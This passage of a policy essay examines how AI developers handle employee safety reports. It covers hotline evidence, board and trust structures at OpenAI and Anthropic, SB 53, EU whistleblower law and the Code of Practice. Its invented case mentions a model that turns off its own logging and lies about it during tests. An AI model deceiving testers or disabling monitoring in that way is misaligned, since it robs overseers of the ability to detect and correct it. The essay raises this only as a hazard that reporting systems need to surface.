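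Some figures used to warn people off internal reporting are less alarming than they look. AIWI notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, involve people who first reported internally. That is the share of retaliation victims who reported internally, not the share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation. Suppose 1,000 people report internally and 19 suffer retaliation, while 100 go only to the regulator and one does. Internal reporters would make up 95% of the victims, but their risk would be 1.9%, compared with 1% for the others. People who go only to the regulator are also harder to punish because their employers may not know who they are.

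### Do internal reports prevent trouble?

In the largest study of the question, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data came from NAVEX, the hotline provider that Anthropic uses. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. In Harvard Business Review, the researchers wrote that each standard deviation increase in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. A standard deviation here is roughly the gap between a typical company and one with more reports than five-sixths of the others.

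The study's link between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits is evidence against the view that a busy hotline signals a troubled company. It fits Edmondson's finding that better-led hospital units recorded more errors. But a well-run company may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons, so the study cannot prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A company can also reduce lawsuits by settling grievances early, which does nothing for the public.

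Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, for which courts and regulators have long-established rules. A model that deceives its testers may not lead to a lawsuit for years, or it may lead to a disaster too large for any settlement to cover. The study gives AI developers a good reason to want more reports, but it does not estimate how many AI hazards they would identify through those reports.

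AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies, which found that a third of those harmed financially by misconduct had uncovered over 80% of the damage through their whistleblowing channels. EQS sells software for such channels, and companies cannot know how much damage they never uncovered.

### What a board needs to hear about its chief executive

Directors get most of their information from the chief executive, whom they are supposed to supervise. The chief executive briefs them, and managers who depend on the chief executive write the board papers. If the chief executive is harsh or misleading, a board needs several things at once to find out and act.

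The board needs **independent directors**, who do not owe their wealth, job or social life to the chief executive. These directors need **direct access to staff**, for example by meeting the head of safety testing every quarter with no executive present. If the meetings are routine, attending one does not mark anybody as a complainer. The directors also need the **power to commission an inquiry** by an outside firm, which can read messages and interview people before the board decides anything, and the **power to dismiss** the chief executive in practice as well as on paper.

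OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but the law firm's review came only after he had been reinstated. An inquiry before the dismissal would have tested Sutskever's seventy pages of material against other people's accounts and given the board findings to share with staff.

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a model's release until its safety concerns were addressed. These changes made the committee more independent, and its power to delay a release matters to the hypothetical tester. The full board still decides whether to dismiss the chief executive.

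The committee's weak point is its access to safety concerns. Under the OpenAI policy, concerns reach it when Compliance, working with experts inside the company, considers this appropriate. The committee cannot tell from the concerns it receives whether Compliance closed others too soon, but it could check a sample of the closed ones. Suppose Compliance closes 50 concerns in a year without telling the committee, and should have passed five of them on. If the chair reads ten of the 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about 69%. Compliance would also know that the chair might read any file it closed.

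OpenAI may notify a different committee, the audit committee, about serious misconduct. So one group of directors might hear that an executive bullies people while another hears that safety reports have been arriving late. Neither group would see the connection unless they shared what they had heard.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the internal safety advisory group. The institute also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives. A reporting channel that bypasses executives is of limited use if they can reverse the result.

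### Anthropic's trust and its founders

In an unusual arrangement, Anthropic shares control of the company with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose directors and advise the company on the benefits and risks of AI. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they select new trustees in consultation with it.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Under the terms in the 26 October filing, the trust elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The founders hold those votes through a single special share that belongs to a company of which all seven are members (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

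Formally, Anthropic's board is better placed than most to dismiss its chief executive. Directors appoint and remove the chief executive, so a majority chosen by the trust could dismiss Amodei against the founders' wishes, and the founders could not use their ordinary votes to replace those directors. But Amodei would still share control of just over half the votes on other matters after his dismissal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders lose this control only after their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Staff loyal to the founders could also threaten to leave with them, which is the problem that defeated OpenAI's board.

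A vacant board seat can matter as much as the formal rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board as it stood on 7 October, before the filing. The trust chose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust, one chosen by investors, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Because the chief executive could break ties, he could have decided a three-to-three vote on his own dismissal in his favour, unless another rule required him to stand aside. This is a point about the board's structure and implies nothing about how Dario Amodei treats people. The trust could close the gap by filling its seat promptly, or the company could bar chief executives from breaking ties in votes about themselves.

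The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how shareholders could change or dissolve the trust. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

The trustees also depend on others for information. They choose directors and give advice, but neither role gives them access to test logs, and a trustee who knows nothing about an executive's conduct has no reason to look for a director who would challenge it. The trustees could meet privately each year with randomly selected safety staff, which would take little time or money. Random selection protects the staff who attend, because an executive cannot infer from the list who asked to speak.

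### A hotline instead of a conversation

An executive who dislikes bad news can use the hotline as an excuse to stop listening. Staff may then feel that they have to file a formal report to raise an ordinary concern, and many will decide it isn't worth it. Transformer's writer, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, says they usually raise a concern informally more than once, then try the official channel, and go to the press only when that fails too. A manager has therefore often had a chance to deal with a concern before it reaches the hotline.

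Companies can also use the hotline to find out which managers do not listen. Compliance can ask each reporter whether they told their manager first and, if not, why not. If eight of a year's ten reports from one department came from people who had been afraid to tell the same executive, the board would know which executive to investigate. If the department is large enough, the board's papers could name the executive without identifying the reporters.

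People also need to be able to learn about a reporting channel without revealing that they might use it. One AI employee told AIWI that even asking about the company's procedures felt uncomfortable. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. A company can quickly solve this second problem by making the training compulsory for everyone.

Another objection is that the company still judges complaints about itself. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and her co-writers Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that a voluntary system lets a developer share what it likes and hide the rest. They point out that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Koch leads AIWI, and Turner resigned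 from Google DeepMind after his own proposal failed there, so both already had a view on the question. But the objection holds even if the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, as OpenAI maintains, because outsiders cannot check that claim. An independent auditor who could read closed cases, and publish totals without the company's approval, would resolve most of the objection.

### Misuse

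People who have no safety concern can also misuse reporting channels. An employee who expects a bad review might file a report so that any later dismissal looks like retaliation. Someone might report a rival before a promotion, or leak a training method and call it whistleblowing. OpenAI does not protect people who knowingly make false claims. It also forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects (OpenAI, 2026).

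The risk to trade secrets is a poor argument against internal reporting channels, especially a route to the company's own directors, because nothing leaves the company. The risk is real when documents go to the press, so the argument is strongest against laws that protect public disclosure. According to The Information, AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have used this argument to lobby against whistleblower protection laws.

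Dated records help with many of the remaining cases in which an employee may have a selfish motive for reporting. If a manager documented poor work in March and the employee reported a hazard in May, the company can show that the criticism came first. The company still needs to check the hazard, because an employee with a selfish motive may have found a model that hides its actions. False accusations do more damage when they concern a person's conduct, so in those cases the accused should hear the allegation and be able to answer it before anyone decides on a penalty.

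Companies need to treat honest mistakes in safety reports differently from lies. Suppose a developer receives 100 safety reports in a year, 80 turn out to be harmless faults, and each takes a reviewer five hours. Reviewers would spend 400 hours on false alarms, or about ten weeks of one person's work. The developer could save that time by reprimanding people whose reports come to nothing, but testers can't know beforehand whether their reports will be among the 80 or the 20, so reprimands could also deter them from reporting real problems.

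## What the law requires and protects

A developer can change its own reporting policy at any time, but it cannot take away its staff's legal rights. As of December 2026, those rights are broader in the European Union than in California, where several of the largest developers are based. A bill covering AI staff has been before Congress since May 2025. Almost all of these rules forbid punishing people for reports they have made, but very few address how leaders treat staff before a report.

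### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some duties fall only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a "critical safety incident". One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law does not cover contractors, and it may not cover an engineer who discovers a danger by accident, as staff often do. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late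 amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list, and neither are outside evaluators such as METR. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

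- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
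- The developer has broken the law's own safety rules. These require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Under the second ground for protection in SB 53, an employee who reasonably believes that a large developer has ignored its published framework can report that without estimating how many people might die. How useful this protection is depends on how much the company promised in its framework. Critics sometimes overlook this ground. For example, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold.

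Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report concerned. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with recognising that staff need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

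The duty to inform directors addresses one of the gaps in the invented case, where the board learned only that the model had passed every required test, but it covers only reports made through the anonymous channel. The tester wrote to a team lead, as most people would, so the company could lawfully have told its directors nothing about the three runs.

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the penalty. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. This helps employees a good deal, because the company usually holds the records that would reveal its motives. A court can also temporarily halt the penalty, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to do so.

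From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports the office has reviewed. These will be among the first official figures on AI whistleblowing, but they will exclude concerns that staff raised only inside their company.

### European protection

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, and the AI Act extended it to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They are protected only if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. They can report to an authority without telling their employer first. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent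 danger.

Employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Both time limits are too long for a warning raised four days before a launch.

The directive lists many forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and poor performance reviews as well as intimidation, harassment and ostracism, whereas SB 53 does not define the word. Under the directive, once someone shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must justify its actions. But the directive works through the laws of each member state, so it is much more certain to help a tester in Paris than one in San Francisco.

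The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through a secure inbox. A tester who distrusts every manager can therefore reach a regulator directly. The tool is less useful to someone who isn't sure that three odd test runs mean anything and wants to ask a colleague first.

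### A measure on risk culture

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer than any of these laws to addressing abrasive leadership. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Developers can instead show compliance in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

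In Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture and to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models) approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure gives seven example indicators, paraphrased here alongside ways a company with a frightening executive could still appear to satisfy them.

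| Indicator of a healthy risk culture | How it could coexist with a frightening executive |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff | The executive presents the framework on Monday and shouts at a manager on Tuesday |
| Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them | Review meetings invite objections that nobody dares to make |
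| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment | Testers get no launch bonus but own shares that a delay could devalue |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | The most worried people have left or did not answer |
| Staff actively use internal channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | Staff report small faults and withhold the ones that threaten a launch |
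| The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The yearly e-mail goes out on time |
| The company does not retaliate, including by creating a hostile work environment, against people who take information about systemic risks to the authorities | Nobody has dared to go to the authorities |

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, highlights tone, incentives, independence and working channels in its summary of the measure. The fourth indicator is the most unusual because it concerns whether staff feel able to speak, whereas most rules cover only whether a channel exists. It could reveal a problem even if nobody had filed a complaint. However, the Code sets no minimum survey score, and a company-wide average could hide one executive whose teams are afraid.

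The first indicator is weaker than it sounds, because its example of good tone concerns whether leaders explain a document, not how they react to someone who brings bad news. The seventh mentions a hostile work environment, but only for people who have gone to the authorities. A tester whose boss turns hostile after an ordinary conversation would have to rely on the vaguer promise that staff can challenge decisions.

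### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues report that this version also covers contractors. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the defence bill still had separate House and Senate committee versions in mid-October, so the amendment had not become law by then.

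The bill would also make it impossible for staff to sign these rights away. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider this important because even an unenforceable confidentiality agreement can frighten people who cannot afford a lawsuit. The bill would not protect disclosures to the press or campaign groups, and Bullock and Arnold expect it would not cover highly speculative fears about the future.

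Federal law could also reduce the protections Californians already have. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so whether staff lost protections would depend on what the final bill exempted or put in their place.

The White House has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. The accord commits each company to four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them.

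On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, both "to monitor model safety", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

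The accord's description of the auditors' job does not require them to examine culture. They are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the controls concern what models can do and whether the models break into systems. An auditor could still decide that a control is not working if staff are afraid to report what it detects. In the invented case, an auditor who checked only the software would find that the logs had correctly recorded the model's behaviour, and might never learn that the finding had been reduced to half a line by the time it reached the executive.

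The board committee could help more because it is meant to hear directly from the teams that operate the controls, so directors would not depend entirely on the chief executive's account. But the committee could still receive the safety team's mild label instead of the tester's logs.

### The tester's case

Suppose the tester works in California and the company dismisses them a month after the launch. The company's lawyers might first argue that SB 53 does not cover someone whose job is to check how a model handles office tasks. If the tester is covered, telling the team lead was enough, since the lead had authority over the tester.

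The tester would find it harder to show that they reasonably believed they were reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. A model that switches off its own recording software and lies about it is arguably escaping its developer's control. But three such runs during office tasks are weak evidence of a risk of 50 deaths. The tester would have a better case if the company had promised in its published framework to investigate signs of deception before any release.

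The tester's wording would also count against them. They wrote "odd logging behaviour, may be our setup", and a company could fairly question whether someone who wrote that believed the public was in danger. People who soften a report to avoid angering a harsh executive can lose the legal protection meant to make reporting safe. A tester who wants protection should describe the possible danger plainly and state the uncertainty separately, for example by writing that the model hid its actions in three runs and that a fault in the setup has not been ruled out.

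SB 53 might also have required the company to report the finding to the state's Office of Emergency Services, if the deception met the definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody had designed the test to provoke the deception, so it meets that part of the definition, but the company could dispute that the risk of catastrophe had materially risen. Even if the deception qualified, the company would have 15 days to report it unless it threatened imminent death or serious injury. Counted from the Thursday when the tester read the logs, that deadline would fall ten days after the release.

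If the company keeps the tester on but the executive shouts at them and leaves them out of meetings, the outcome in California is uncertain because SB 53 does not define retaliation. In a 2005 case against L'Oréal under the state's discrimination law, California's Supreme Court held that retaliation must materially affect someone's conditions of employment, and that actions likely only to anger or upset them are not enough. It also held that courts should consider a series of small injuries together. One outburst would therefore probably not count, but six months without access to release meetings might, because the tester could lose work that a promotion depends on.

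The tester would be in a stronger position in Paris, because the directive names intimidation and ostracism, but they would still have to connect their treatment to a protected report. An executive who shouts at everybody could defend against a retaliation claim by arguing that the tester was treated no worse than colleagues who had reported nothing.

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical danger that breaks no law. A company's new model can be tricked into planning cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents its test results. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal remedy.

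SB 53 only partly fills that gap. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below its threshold of $1 billion, so the employee would have to argue that the attacks could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or that the company had broken its published framework. The federal bill would be easier to use because it has no such threshold. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a known danger could already breach it. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly violating them.

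Even under a strong law, it can be hard to prove why someone was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and not because of her objections. She denies discriminating against anyone. The public record does not show which account is true, and the same is the case for OpenAI's later dismissals of three researchers.

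### When nobody has reported anything

All these disputes begin with a report. In the invented case, the most important harsh act came months earlier, when the executive shouted at a manager who had asked for another week. The tester had reported nothing by then and suffered no penalty, so had no retaliation claim. The manager might have had one, but only if the request for a week counted as a protected warning about danger. Retaliation law also offered no remedy for the caution that sixty people learned.

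Under the earlier inequality, protection against dismissal may not be enough to get a tester to speak. In the starting case, the expected benefit of speaking is 3. Suppose the tester sees a 10% chance of dismissal, with a loss of 20, and an 80% chance of public humiliation, with a loss of 4. The expected penalties are 2 and 3.2, which total 5.2, so the tester stays silent. A perfect law against dismissal would remove the 2, but the remaining 3.2 would still exceed the benefit. If the executive stopped humiliating people, only the 2 would remain, and the tester would speak even without the law. With a larger risk of dismissal or more valuable shares, the law would matter more than the executive's manner.

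Workplace bullying is mostly legal in the United States unless it is linked to a protected characteristic such as race or sex. California requires employers to cover "abusive conduct" in their harassment training but does not ban it in general. France bans repeated acts that degrade a person's working conditions, and its courts have applied this ban to company policy as well as to individual bullies. In January 2025, its highest court upheld the convictions of former France Télécom executives over a plan to cut jobs by making staff want to leave. The French law protects workers' dignity and health, so a court could apply it without finding that anyone had withheld a safety concern.

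### Whether to regulate culture

The main argument for regulating workplace culture is that retaliation law depends on someone first taking the risk of reporting a concern. If everyone is too frightened to report, a company has no retaliation cases and appears to obey the law. A regulator who could examine the workplace itself could act before anyone was punished. Another argument is that a developer that encourages employees to report problems will sometimes delay a launch while its rivals go ahead, and a common rule would reduce that disadvantage.

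Regulators in other industries already act when employees do not feel free to raise safety concerns. In March 2016 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority about a "chilled work environment" among operators at its Watts Bar nuclear plant. The commission asked for a plan to correct this without first having to prove that a manager had punished a particular operator. But it had inspectors based at the plant and decades of experience with reactors, and no regulator has comparable access to AI developers.

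The term "healthy risk culture" is vague, which is a serious objection to requiring it by law. An executive can understand a rule against firing people for reporting, but this term doesn't clearly separate harsh treatment from a high standard. Inspectors might disagree about whether demanding two hundred more runs by morning is oppressive or careful. Leaders who feared a complaint might stop asking hard questions, and testing would get worse. Legislators could reduce the problem by defining specific acts, such as threatening or publicly humiliating someone who raises a concern, but such a narrow definition would not cover an executive who politely ignores reports.

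Companies can also comply with a rule about culture without changing their culture. If a regulator required 80% of staff to say they feel comfortable raising concerns, managers would have a reason to press their teams for good scores, and frightened teams would be the most likely to give them. Tests with planted faults are harder to manipulate because the company does not know where the faults are. A regulator could also require developers to disclose survey results with the response rate, and to let an outsider compare what testers first wrote with what executives read.

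Cost is another obstacle to regulating culture. Bullock and Arnold defend whistleblower laws partly on the ground that they require companies to do little more than refrain from retaliating. A rule on culture would require surveys, auditors and inspections. Some industry groups opposed even SB 53, which barely touches culture. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, although Anthropic supported the bill.

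Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to oppose measuring culture than to oppose protecting leaks. A survey about whether employees feel able to raise concerns contains nothing about how to train a model. An auditor who traces individual concerns does need to read test logs, and one who works for several developers might carry ideas between them. Confidentiality duties and a ban of some months on working for a rival would limit that risk. SB 53 already exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report to another agency.

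A law requiring companies to measure and disclose how readily staff report safety concerns would be easier to defend than a ban on harshness, because inspectors would not have to judge anyone's manner. Boards could also keep a demanding executive whose staff report faults promptly. But disclosure works only if someone acts on the results, and a board could comply fully with such a law while doing nothing about low scores under one executive.
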